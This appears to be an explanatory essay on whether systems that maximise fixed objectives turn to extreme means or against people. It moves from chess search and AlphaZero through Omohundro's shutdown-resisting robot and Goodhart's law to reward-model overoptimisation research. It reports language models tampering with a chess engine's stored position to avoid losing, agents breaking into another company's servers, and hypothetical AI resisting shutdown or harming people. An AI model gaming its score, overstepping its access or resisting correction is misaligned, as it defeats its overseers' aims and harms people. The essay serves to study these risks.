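# Do systems that maximise a fixed objective turn to extreme means, and do they turn against people?

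## How a game program chooses its move

A maximiser is a system that takes whichever available option it expects to score highest. Chess programs are the best-known example. They give each legal move a number and play the one with the highest. Since 2008 some AI researchers have argued that a more general machine following the same rule would resist shutdown, gather resources and harm people who stood in its way. Others reply that a fixed scoring rule produces only narrow and predictable behaviour, as it does in chess. Much of the disagreement depends on how the rule works, which is easiest to see in a board game.

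Every game program needs an objective, a rule that gives every outcome a score. In chess, a win might count +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An objective is fixed if the system cannot revise it in light of what people want. A chess program's objective is fixed because nothing anyone tells the program during a game changes what counts as a win. A state describes the situation at one moment, which in chess means where the pieces stand and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move, which leads from one state to another. The states and actions form a decision tree, with the present position at the root, a branch for every move, further branches for every reply, and finished games at the tips.

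Search means going through this tree to find the first move that leads to the best result. A program's search space is the set of actions and plans it can consider, and for a chess program it contains only sequences of legal moves. Scores are given only at the tips of the tree, where the game ends. Charikar and Sadigh (2019) point out in *Lecture 9* of an AI course at Stanford that a player earns nothing for capturing pieces, however many, unless the game ends in a win.

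### A tree with two moves

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and something outside its control then determines which of two outcomes follows. Move A leads to an outcome worth either 3 or 9, and move B leads to one worth either 5 or 6.

| Move | Possible outcomes | Worst outcome | Average with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 or 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

If an opponent makes the second choice and always picks the outcome that is worst for the program, A is worth 3 and B is worth 5, so the program plays B. This procedure is called minimax because the program chooses the move that maximises its score, while the opponent chooses the reply that minimises it. Playing B guarantees the program at least 5, whatever the opponent does.

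If a fair coin makes the second choice, the program should compare the moves by expected utility instead of by worst case. The expected utility of a move is its average score, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It is ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6 for A and ½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5 for B, so the program plays A. More generally, suppose the worse outcome follows either move with probability p, which is 0.5 for the coin and 1 for a perfect opponent. Then A is worth 9 − 6p and B is worth 6 − p. These are equal at p = 0.6, so A is better when p is lower than that and B is better when it is higher.

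The best move changed even though the scores in the table stayed the same. What a maximiser does therefore depends as much on what it assumes about the world as on its objective. Charikar and Sadigh illustrate this with three bins of two numbers each: −50 and 50, 1 and 3, and −5 and 15. A player picks a bin and somebody else draws a number from it. The first bin is best if that person is helping, the second if that person is an enemy, and the third if the draw is random.

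Minimax uses only the order of the scores, so changing the 9 to 900 would not affect its choice of B. Expected utility also depends on the size of the scores. If the 9 were lowered to 7, the average for A would fall to 5, and B would be the better move even with the coin.

For a deeper tree, the program starts at the ends of the branches and works back. The objective sets the value of each finished game. When the program is to move, a position takes the value of the best position that can follow it. When the opponent is to move, it takes the value of the worst, and when chance decides, it takes the average. Once the program has worked back to the current position, it plays the move with the highest value.

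### When the tree is too large

A computer can treat tic-tac-toe in this way from beginning to end because the game is small. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs (Plaat, 2026), gives the number of legal positions as 5,478. Chess has around 10^47, and a machine that dealt with one position every billionth of a second would need about 3 × 10^30 years for them. The number of possible games is larger still, because many different sequences of moves pass through the same position. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, roughly estimated it at 10^120 for chess, as *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) explains. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and he assumed a game of 40 such pairs.

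Some of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program, facing the hostile opponent in the two-move tree, examines B first and finds that it is worth 5. It then turns to A and finds the outcome worth 3. Since the opponent could choose that outcome, A is worth at most 3, less than B, and the program can drop it without looking at the 9. Alpha-beta pruning uses this shortcut throughout the tree and gets the same answer as full minimax. In the best case, according to Plaat, it reduces the number of final positions to about the square root, so a million becomes about a thousand. But for chess, the square root of 10^120 is 10^60, which is still far too many to search.

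Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) proposed stopping the search early and estimating the score of the position reached. Programmers call the formula for this estimate an evaluation function. The version in the Stanford lecture gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the same for the opponent's pieces, and adds smaller terms for things like freedom of movement. These points are a guess at who will win, not part of the objective, and the guess can be badly wrong. For example, a count of pieces is misleading if the queen will be captured on the next move. Plaat therefore treats such estimates as reliable only in quiet positions, and leaves captures and other tactics to the search.

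For decades people wrote and tuned these formulas by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned its own formula. AlphaZero contains a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes in a position and produces a policy and an estimate of the final result. The policy is a probability for each move that reflects how promising it looks. The search uses both outputs to simulate many lines of play from the current position, favouring moves to which the policy gives a high probability, that have led to good estimates so far, or that it has seldom tried. The program then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

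AlphaZero began with random settings and played against itself. After each game, the training process compared the network's estimates with the actual result (−1, 0 or +1) and its policy with the moves the search had rated highest, then adjusted the network to narrow both gaps. After four hours of training on several thousand specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program of the time with a hand-written evaluation function. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish's developers later adopted a learned evaluation too, and removed the hand-written function entirely in Stockfish 16.1. They kept the heavy search, and Stockfish 18 examines more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware.

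Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search or a training process selects for a higher score. AlphaZero is subject to it both in training, where 700,000 rounds of adjustment favoured whatever led to wins, and at each move, when the search selects among candidate moves. More training or more search made it play better. Much of what it learned had not been programmed in. The designers supplied the rules of chess and the score of a finished game, but no value for a queen and no advice on how to open. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered on its own all twelve of the openings that people play most.

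### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) said that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". Without precautions, he argued, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need to be programmed to do these things, because they would follow from pursuing its goal. Omohundro (2016) later explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the robot cannot play chess when it is off and plays better with more resources.

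The robot in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) differs from AlphaZero in its objective and its available actions. AlphaZero's objective covers only the game in progress, so whether the program will still be running tomorrow does not affect its score. The robot's objective rewards winning as many games as possible against good players, so every future game counts. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by "taking actions in the world", whereas AlphaZero can only move pieces. An obvious objection to the argument is therefore that a chess program cannot leave its game.

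Omohundro offered an argument but no experiment, and he meant it to apply to "sufficiently powerful" systems, which the chess programs of 2008 were not. He proposed writing human values into the objective, and did not conclude that people should not build such machines.

### Unintended means and antagonism

The chess robot raises two separate questions that are easily confused. The first is whether maximising a fixed objective leads a system to extreme or unintended ways of raising its score. The second is whether it leads the system to act against people. A chess program that finds a sacrifice no grandmaster would have considered has used extreme means without hurting anyone, while a vandal can be hostile without maximising anything.

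"Acting against people" also covers several different things, which the two-move tree can help distinguish. With the coin still in the tree, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5.5. If one of the two moves also injures a bystander, the program's choice depends on the weight of the injury in its objective.

Indifference means giving people's interests no weight, for or against. An indifferent program plays A whether A or B is the move that injures the bystander, because the injury does not enter the sum. If the objective subtracted one point for an injury, a harmful A would fall to 5 and the program would switch to B. Omohundro wanted designers to include this kind of penalty.

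Conflict means acting against people as a means to some other goal. It can arise whenever harm is useful, without any dislike of people or any change to the indifferent program's objective. If A is worth 6 because it pushes aside a person reaching for the off switch, the weight on injury is still zero, but injuring the person is now part of how the program gets its score. In Omohundro's 2013 example, a robot becomes a killer because nothing in its objective "gives a negative weight to murder" and a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it.

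Hostility means treating harm to people, or power over them, as desirable in itself. In the tree, it is a positive weight on those outcomes. If an injury adds one point and B is the harmful move, B's score rises to 6.5 and the program plays it, even though B is the worse move by the original scores. A hostile system will give up some of its other goals to do harm, while a system that is merely in conflict with people has no reason to continue once the harm stops being useful.

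One act is often not enough to tell an indifferent program from a hostile one. When A is the harmful move, both play A. The difference shows only when doing harm would set the system back in some other way. Omohundro blurs the distinction a little by comparing his robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", which suggests malice. His reasoning supports indifference and the conflict that can grow out of it, but not hostility.

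Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a chess program works against its opponent on every move. This antagonism (a general word for conflict and hostility) comes from the rules of the game, and both players accept it when they sit down. An objective such as winning as many games as possible doesn't add to it, and has no term for people who aren't playing. Chess can therefore give a false impression of where antagonism comes from.

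## What changes when the program can act outside the game

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post replying to Omohundro, is the best defence of the objection that a chess program cannot leave its game. It comes from REINS, a research project on responsible AI systems that Jan Broersen led at Utrecht University.

The post begins by denying that present AI systems have goals. People write the algorithm and define the search space, so the goal of winning at chess belongs to them. Neural networks don't change this, because learning is just another way of finding good strategies within chess. But the main argument doesn't depend on that. REINS accepts describing a program as if it had goals (philosophers call this the intentional stance) and argues that what Omohundro feared would still be impossible "by definition". A chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space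 for which its designers defined it, so more computing power could never lead the program to a plan outside that space, such as stealing hardware or torturing a grandmaster.

This is correct for AlphaZero, which would still examine nothing but legal moves if it had a thousand times more computing power.

REINS concedes that a program able to search over actions outside chess would find the tactics Omohundro described. It gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and says that people who taught it chess should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. The post dismisses this case as begging the question, because the designers supplied the dangerous actions. But Omohundro's robot had such actions from the start. Omohundro and REINS therefore agree about what each kind of machine would do, and disagree only about which kind people will build.

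The project's *Final Report Summary*, which the European Commission published on CORDIS, went further, saying that warnings of an AI takeover "have no ground" and that the real danger was overestimating AI, because people then hand responsibilities to machines that cannot handle them. That is a claim about how capable AI is and will become, so it needs evidence that the search-space argument does not need.

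The words "by definition" are also too strong. Designers can list the moves a program may make without knowing everything those moves will do. One tic-tac-toe program, playing on a board without edges, won with a legal move to a square so far away that rival programs crashed when they tried to extend their copies of the board.

### Wiener and Samuel

The argument is much older than Omohundro's paper. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), debated a version of it in the journal *Science* with Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that improved with practice.

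In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued, against popular belief, that a machine can produce things people have not put into it, and used checkers programs as evidence. Programs with a fixed evaluation function seem rigid to their opponents. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights in its evaluation function best fit the wins and losses, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen what to weigh but not the final weights, and the program's tactics could be "quite unforeseen".

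Wiener was more worried about what would happen when such machines did more than play checkers. He imagined one in charge of the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning that game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival for "a nominal victory on points". The points are a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. He also gave the more everyday example of a bottle factory set to maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it.

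In his reply that September, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), commenting on Wiener's work, still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes a related view, that tales of AI that wants to survive and seize resources "say more about us than they do about language models".

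Samuel conceded more than he probably meant to with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. If a program works out that it must stay switched on to win more games, staying on is a subsidiary intention, derived from the programmer's goal by the programmer's rules. Omohundro's argument requires only this kind of derivation, not a will or magic.

In 1981, Samuel based his case on the good that computers had done. But he also noted that people in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world, and that computers' main use had turned out to be storing and processing information. Most of his evidence therefore came from machines that could do little else.

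### Widening a chess program one part at a time

Whether a program could do what Omohundro described depends on the actions it can take, its model of the world, what its score refers to, and how far ahead it plans. A chess game that the program is losing shows what each of these contributes.

Suppose a program has a 10% chance of winning its current game and will otherwise lose. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, playing on has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The computer stores the position in a file, and the designers now let the program write to files.

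The new action changes little on its own. If the program's model of the world contains only the board, it cannot predict what writing to a file would do. It might still find the trick by trial and error, but it could not plan it.

Next, the designers widen the model to include the file and the software that reads it and announces the winner. The program can now predict that a certain change to the file will make the software announce a win. A model might also include the machine itself and its operators, as the model of Omohundro's robot does. The program could then predict that someone is about to switch it off, or that a person checking the results would believe a false one.

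Whether the program makes the change depends on how its objective defines a win. If a win is whatever the software reports as one, changing the file is worth +1 and the program does it. If a win means checkmate by legal moves from the normal starting position, changing the file gains nothing, so the program keeps playing with an expected score of −0.8. Both objectives are fixed, but the second is closer to what the designers want. It is also harder to build, because something has to check the whole history of the game, and the program may be able to alter those records too.

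The program also has to plan far enough ahead. Finding the file and working out its format takes several steps. The early steps don't improve its position in the game, so a program that judges each step by its immediate effect will never take them.

Cheating may also carry a risk. Let r be the probability that someone notices the change and declares the game lost. Cheating is then worth (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r. A program that would win honestly with probability w and otherwise lose gets 2w − 1 from honest play, so cheating is better when r is less than 1 − w, meaning that getting caught is less likely than losing an honest game. If the program is 95% sure of winning honestly, it cheats only when the risk is under 5%. If it is 90% sure of losing, honest play is worth −0.8, and it cheats whenever the risk is under 90%. The same program with the same objective can therefore play honestly in every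 easy game and cheat in a hard one, and a test with only easy games would not reveal this.

### A program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper was published at a joke conference, but the program was real.

The program read the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, each of which holds a number from 0 to 255. It did not use the picture on the screen and was not given the rules. It was built on the assumption that winning means some of these numbers go up. To find which ones, it searched a short recording of Murphy playing for lists of bytes that tended to rise. It compared the bytes in a list one after another, as a dictionary orders words by their letters, so that world 2, level 1 ranked above world 1, level 4. It gave more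 weight to lists that ended the recording much higher than they started, and the weighted lists together formed the objective.

Murphy's program chose its moves by searching inside an emulator, software that imitates the console and can return to any saved moment. The controller's eight buttons give 256 combinations for each of the 60 frames in a second, so one second of play allows about 10^144 sequences, more than Shannon's estimate of 10^120 possible games of chess. The program tried very few of them. It cut Murphy's recorded button presses into ten-frame pieces, strung the pieces together into 40 possible futures of roughly 1 to 13 seconds, and ran these in the emulator. Then it committed to the ten frames with the best prospects and repeated the process.

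A program can act in a space without searching all of it. Murphy's program used pieces of human play to suggest what was worth trying, much as AlphaZero uses its policy. This bears on another argument in the REINS post, that a fully general search space is unlikely to be manageable.

How well Murphy's early versions played depended heavily on how far ahead they looked. When the program looked only one frame ahead, Mario, the character it controlled, twitched on the spot. With ten frames, he moved along but avoided danger only by luck. When Murphy added several random continuations of 300 to 500 frames, Mario jumped cleanly over his enemies. Dying changed little in the console's memory until the game sent Mario back to a checkpoint, so a program that looked less far ahead than that could not properly avoid death. Murphy never told the program that death was bad, but avoiding it became useful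 for the program's objective once it looked far enough ahead to detect the return to the checkpoint.

Murphy tuned the program on *Super Mario Bros.* and then ran it with the same settings on other games. It was terrible at Tetris, in which the player fits falling blocks together to complete rows. The program stacked blocks as quickly as it could, probably because placing each one earns a few points, and completed no rows. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program pressed pause and never resumed.

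The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed the pause button in his recording to get through the opening menus. In another game, *Bubble Bobble*, the program paused for about a thousand frames on its last life until it found a promising future, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that a paused game looked like modest progress because counters in memory, such as the one for the music, kept rising. The program therefore only had to score a paused game above a finished one, which required no concept of losing.

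Samuel could fairly have said that Murphy had put in everything that came out of this program. Murphy supplied the pause button, the recording and the scoring method, and he could plausibly explain the pause afterwards, but pausing was still not what he wanted from a Tetris player.

### Language models against a chess engine

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested language models in a situation much like the losing game above. Language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and these could also work with the files of the computer that ran the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the experiment, by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, changed the stored position or other files instead of losing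 to Stockfish. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried anything similar only after a hint that normal play would not work.

AI researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had access to the files but left them alone until they got the hint, so access alone was not enough to produce this behaviour. The hint most likely led these two models to consider a plan that the reasoning models had found for themselves.

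*Explanatory Engagement* stresses that the design put honesty in conflict with success, because a model that kept to the rules could expect to lose. By the earlier calculation, a maximiser in such a game would accept almost any risk of getting caught. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat in games they could win. They also don't prove that the models were maximising anything. Nobody programmed the models with a rule that scores every option, and a model might tamper with the files because it read the instruction to win as permission.

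Even so, the study weakens the search-space objection. The researchers gave a game of chess to general-purpose systems that could already operate a computer, rather than adding dangerous actions to a chess algorithm. Giving a narrow task to a system with a wide range of actions is now an ordinary way to use AI, though REINS offered its chess-playing drone as an absurd case. AI systems can also reach beyond files on the same machine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

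### Narrow behaviour and predictable behaviour

Narrowness and predictability are different properties, and the claim that a fixed scoring rule makes a system narrow and predictable conflates them. A system is narrow if it has only a small range of actions, and predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do. A chess engine is narrow, but its moves are hard to predict. An amateur playing Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. If the amateur could reliably predict the engine's next move in any position, they could play as well as the engine by choosing that move themselves.

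Someone who doesn't know the best moves can still predict that a chess engine will beat a human, based on the engine's record and how strongly its search selects for winning. Engines passed human strength decades ago, as *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) points out, although chess remains unsolved.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything their machines did, but he worried that they would understand too late, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He and Samuel were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was right that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions, but people may be able to trace a decision afterwards without having been able to foresee it. AlphaZero, for example, examines far too many positions for anyone to follow during a game.

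The safest prediction about a strong maximiser is that its score will be high, but that prediction is only as informative as the score itself. Murphy could have correctly predicted that his program would try to make numbers in memory go up, yet it did not play Tetris well. It also surprised him in other games. In *Bubble Bobble* it trapped monsters in bubbles and popped them while facing away, which he hadn't known was possible. In *Super Mario Bros.* it exploited a bug that lets Mario stomp on an enemy above him as long as he is moving downward.

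People can confidently predict some things a narrow system will not do. Nobody can list the moves AlphaZero will play in its next game, but it won't rob a bank to pay for chess tutors, as Omohundro's robot might. This part of the REINS argument is sound for such systems, but it no longer holds once a program can write files, send messages or run commands. People can then rule out a harmful plan only if they know how the objective scores it and whether another plan scores higher.

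## Why the highest-scoring plan is often an extreme one

Chess is unusual because the score of a finished game is what the designers care about. Outside games, most objectives are proxies. A website can count clicks, for example, but it can't measure whether people were glad they clicked. A proxy may track the real aim well until a system optimises hard for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

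The adage leaves open how much goes wrong. Strong optimisation sometimes gives people less than the score indicates, and sometimes leaves them worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. The outcome depends on whether the proxy omits something, contains random errors, or fails on plans unlike any that people have checked.

### What the proxy leaves out

Suppose a town divides 10 units of money between two services. The first gets x and the second gets y, so x + y = 10. The true value to the town is √x + √y, so each extra unit for a service does less good than the one before. The proxy for this value is x alone.

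| x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Raising the proxy score from x = 1 benefits the town at first, so someone who tested the proxy with a few small steps from there would find nothing wrong with it. By x = 9 the proxy is nine times as high, but the town is no better off than it was at x = 1. Moving the last unit of money from y to x lowers the town's value by 0.84, more than any earlier unit did, because it takes all the second service has left. A maximiser moves it anyway, because doing so still raises the proxy. The town's value is then 3.16, the lowest that any division of the money can give.

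Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy rises with some of these attributes and leaves out the rest. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, just as y ends up at 0.

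They also proved that, under two conditions, optimising the proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level, whatever search method the system uses. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set.) Second, at least one attribute that the proxy ignores must be able to fall low enough. The town escapes this because y cannot go below 0. It would lose that protection if the second service could run up debts to pay for the first.

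Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The true value is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, it is highest when those two are 7.07 each and the other two are zero, which gives a true value of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the site eventually became worse than it had been at the start.

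They propose two remedies. One is for the system to keep everything the proxy ignores at its present level. That is safe, but it can prevent any gain, as it does here, because the town cannot raise x above 1 while y is held at 9. The other is for people to revise the proxy as they go. At x = 1 an extra unit does more good in the first service, so x is a sensible proxy until x = 5, when the town should change it or stop. This remedy is impossible if the objective is fixed. Otherwise, it works only if the system wastes nothing that it takes from the ignored attributes, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its objective.

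### Picking the luckiest error

A proxy may include everything that matters and still measure it imprecisely. Suppose the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The system picks the plan with the highest proxy score.

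| Plans compared | Winner's proxy score (average) | Winner's true value (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The plan won partly because it was good and partly because its error happened to be large, and here each accounts for half of its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for normal errors: the share of the score that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of values and errors. If the errors had twice the spread, and so four times the variance, only a fifth of the score would be real. This noisier proxy would raise the top score among 1,000 plans to 7.2 but lower the winner's true value to 1.4.

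Nobody is harmed in this example, though. A plan worth 2.3 is much better than a random one, and comparing more plans always helps here. Problems arise when the errors follow a different distribution.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Human height has light tails, and wealth has heavy ones. If two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, nearly all of a very high score comes from the error.

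Suppose the error exceeds s with probability 1/s², for any s above 1. Among 1,000 plans, about one will have an error above 32, and among a million, about one will have an error above 1,000. The true values still follow the bell curve, so the highest is only about 3.2 among 1,000 plans and 4.9 among a million. The highest-scoring plan is therefore nearly always the one with the largest error. Because the errors are independent of the true values, that plan is worth about as much as a random one, so choosing among ten plans would give better results than choosing among a million.

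Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the gain disappears in this way when the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values. They also showed that heavy tails can defeat a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer, and subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the original to give an answer, averaged over the new model's answers. The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically.

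With the errors above, the original model gives an answer with an error of a million about once in a trillion times. Suppose training raises that to once in 100,000 times and changes nothing else. The model's average score rises by 10, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.00015, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. The answers are no better on the whole, because nearly all of them are the same as before.

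Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random and ordinary texts and searched for strings with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed. Using the best string they found in one of every hundred answers would have raised the language model's average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. Heavy tails were therefore probably not a serious problem for these two models, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts.

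Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and give an example to show why this matters. Suppose the proxy measures very good and very bad plans exactly, but adds errors with a standard deviation of 2 to mediocre plans, those worth between −1 and 1. About one plan in 32,000 is truly worth more than 4, while about one in 55 is a mediocre plan with a proxy score above 4. A system that selects for ever higher scores will therefore get almost nothing but mediocre plans, even though no error is heavy-tailed and the errors average out to zero at every level of true value.

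### Plans unlike the ones people checked

A proxy's errors are especially likely to vary from plan to plan when a search goes beyond the cases people used to build the proxy. Suppose people compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and in that range quality rises by one point for every 100 words. A proxy that gives one point per 100 words fits every comparison. But beyond 300 words readers get tired, and each further 100 words lowers quality by one point. An answer of 1,000 words scores 10 on the proxy, but its real quality is 3 − 7 = −4.

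More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the proxy has no errors between 100 and 300 words. The search leaves that range because higher scores are available only outside it. Murphy's game program likewise went beyond its recording when it paused Tetris permanently.

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted such failures into four forms of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues describe. Regressional Goodhart happens when options are selected for lucky errors in their scores. Extremal Goodhart happens when a proxy fails in cases far from those it was based on. Gao and colleagues consider leaving out things people value a closely related problem. Causal Goodhart happens when the proxy and the aim have a common cause. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart happens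 when the system manipulates the measure, as the language models did when they rewrote the stored position in a chess game they were losing.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured where optimisation stops helping. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

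The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. They took the square root because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. The gain in gold score was close to

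- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at the beginning and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls away more slowly, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

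For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n. A thousand answers give d = 2.4 and 60,000 give 3.2. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at about 1,400 answers and would not be entirely lost until about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning doesn't limit d in this way, because each training step starts from the model changed by the previous steps. The same d can also mean different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, so their curves are not directly comparable.

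Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies went wrong more slowly. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. A penalty on the divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The fall in the gold score suggests that lucky errors were not the only cause. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the true value would have kept rising with the proxy score, so the researchers attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Their design could not capture the difference between what judges prefer and what people want. That difference had appeared in earlier work with real human judges, where a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

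These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, which are very weak by 2026 standards, but later studies have found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct training on preferences, and selection among finished answers.

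Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to test how the amount of preference data affects the best achievable result. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, while plain log M explained 99.0% and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The pattern held when they reversed about a third of the labels at random to imitate inconsistent judges.

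Adding data therefore brings improvement very slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In the theory Aouad and colleagues developed alongside the experiment, the safe amount of KL divergence grows with log M. Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, the number of answers one can safely choose from should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, they found each peak using the gold score, which a developer with only a proxy doesn't have.

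Training can also miss the peak completely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that scored surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the training was going very well. The answers were running up against the maximum length the set-up allowed, much as x went to 10 in the town.

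### From a worse answer to a catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when a fixed objective that scores only outcomes would lead to catastrophe. They call a result catastrophic if it is much worse for people than what they would get from an agent that knows nothing about the world or their wishes. Such an agent is harmless because it is incompetent. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and stays there.

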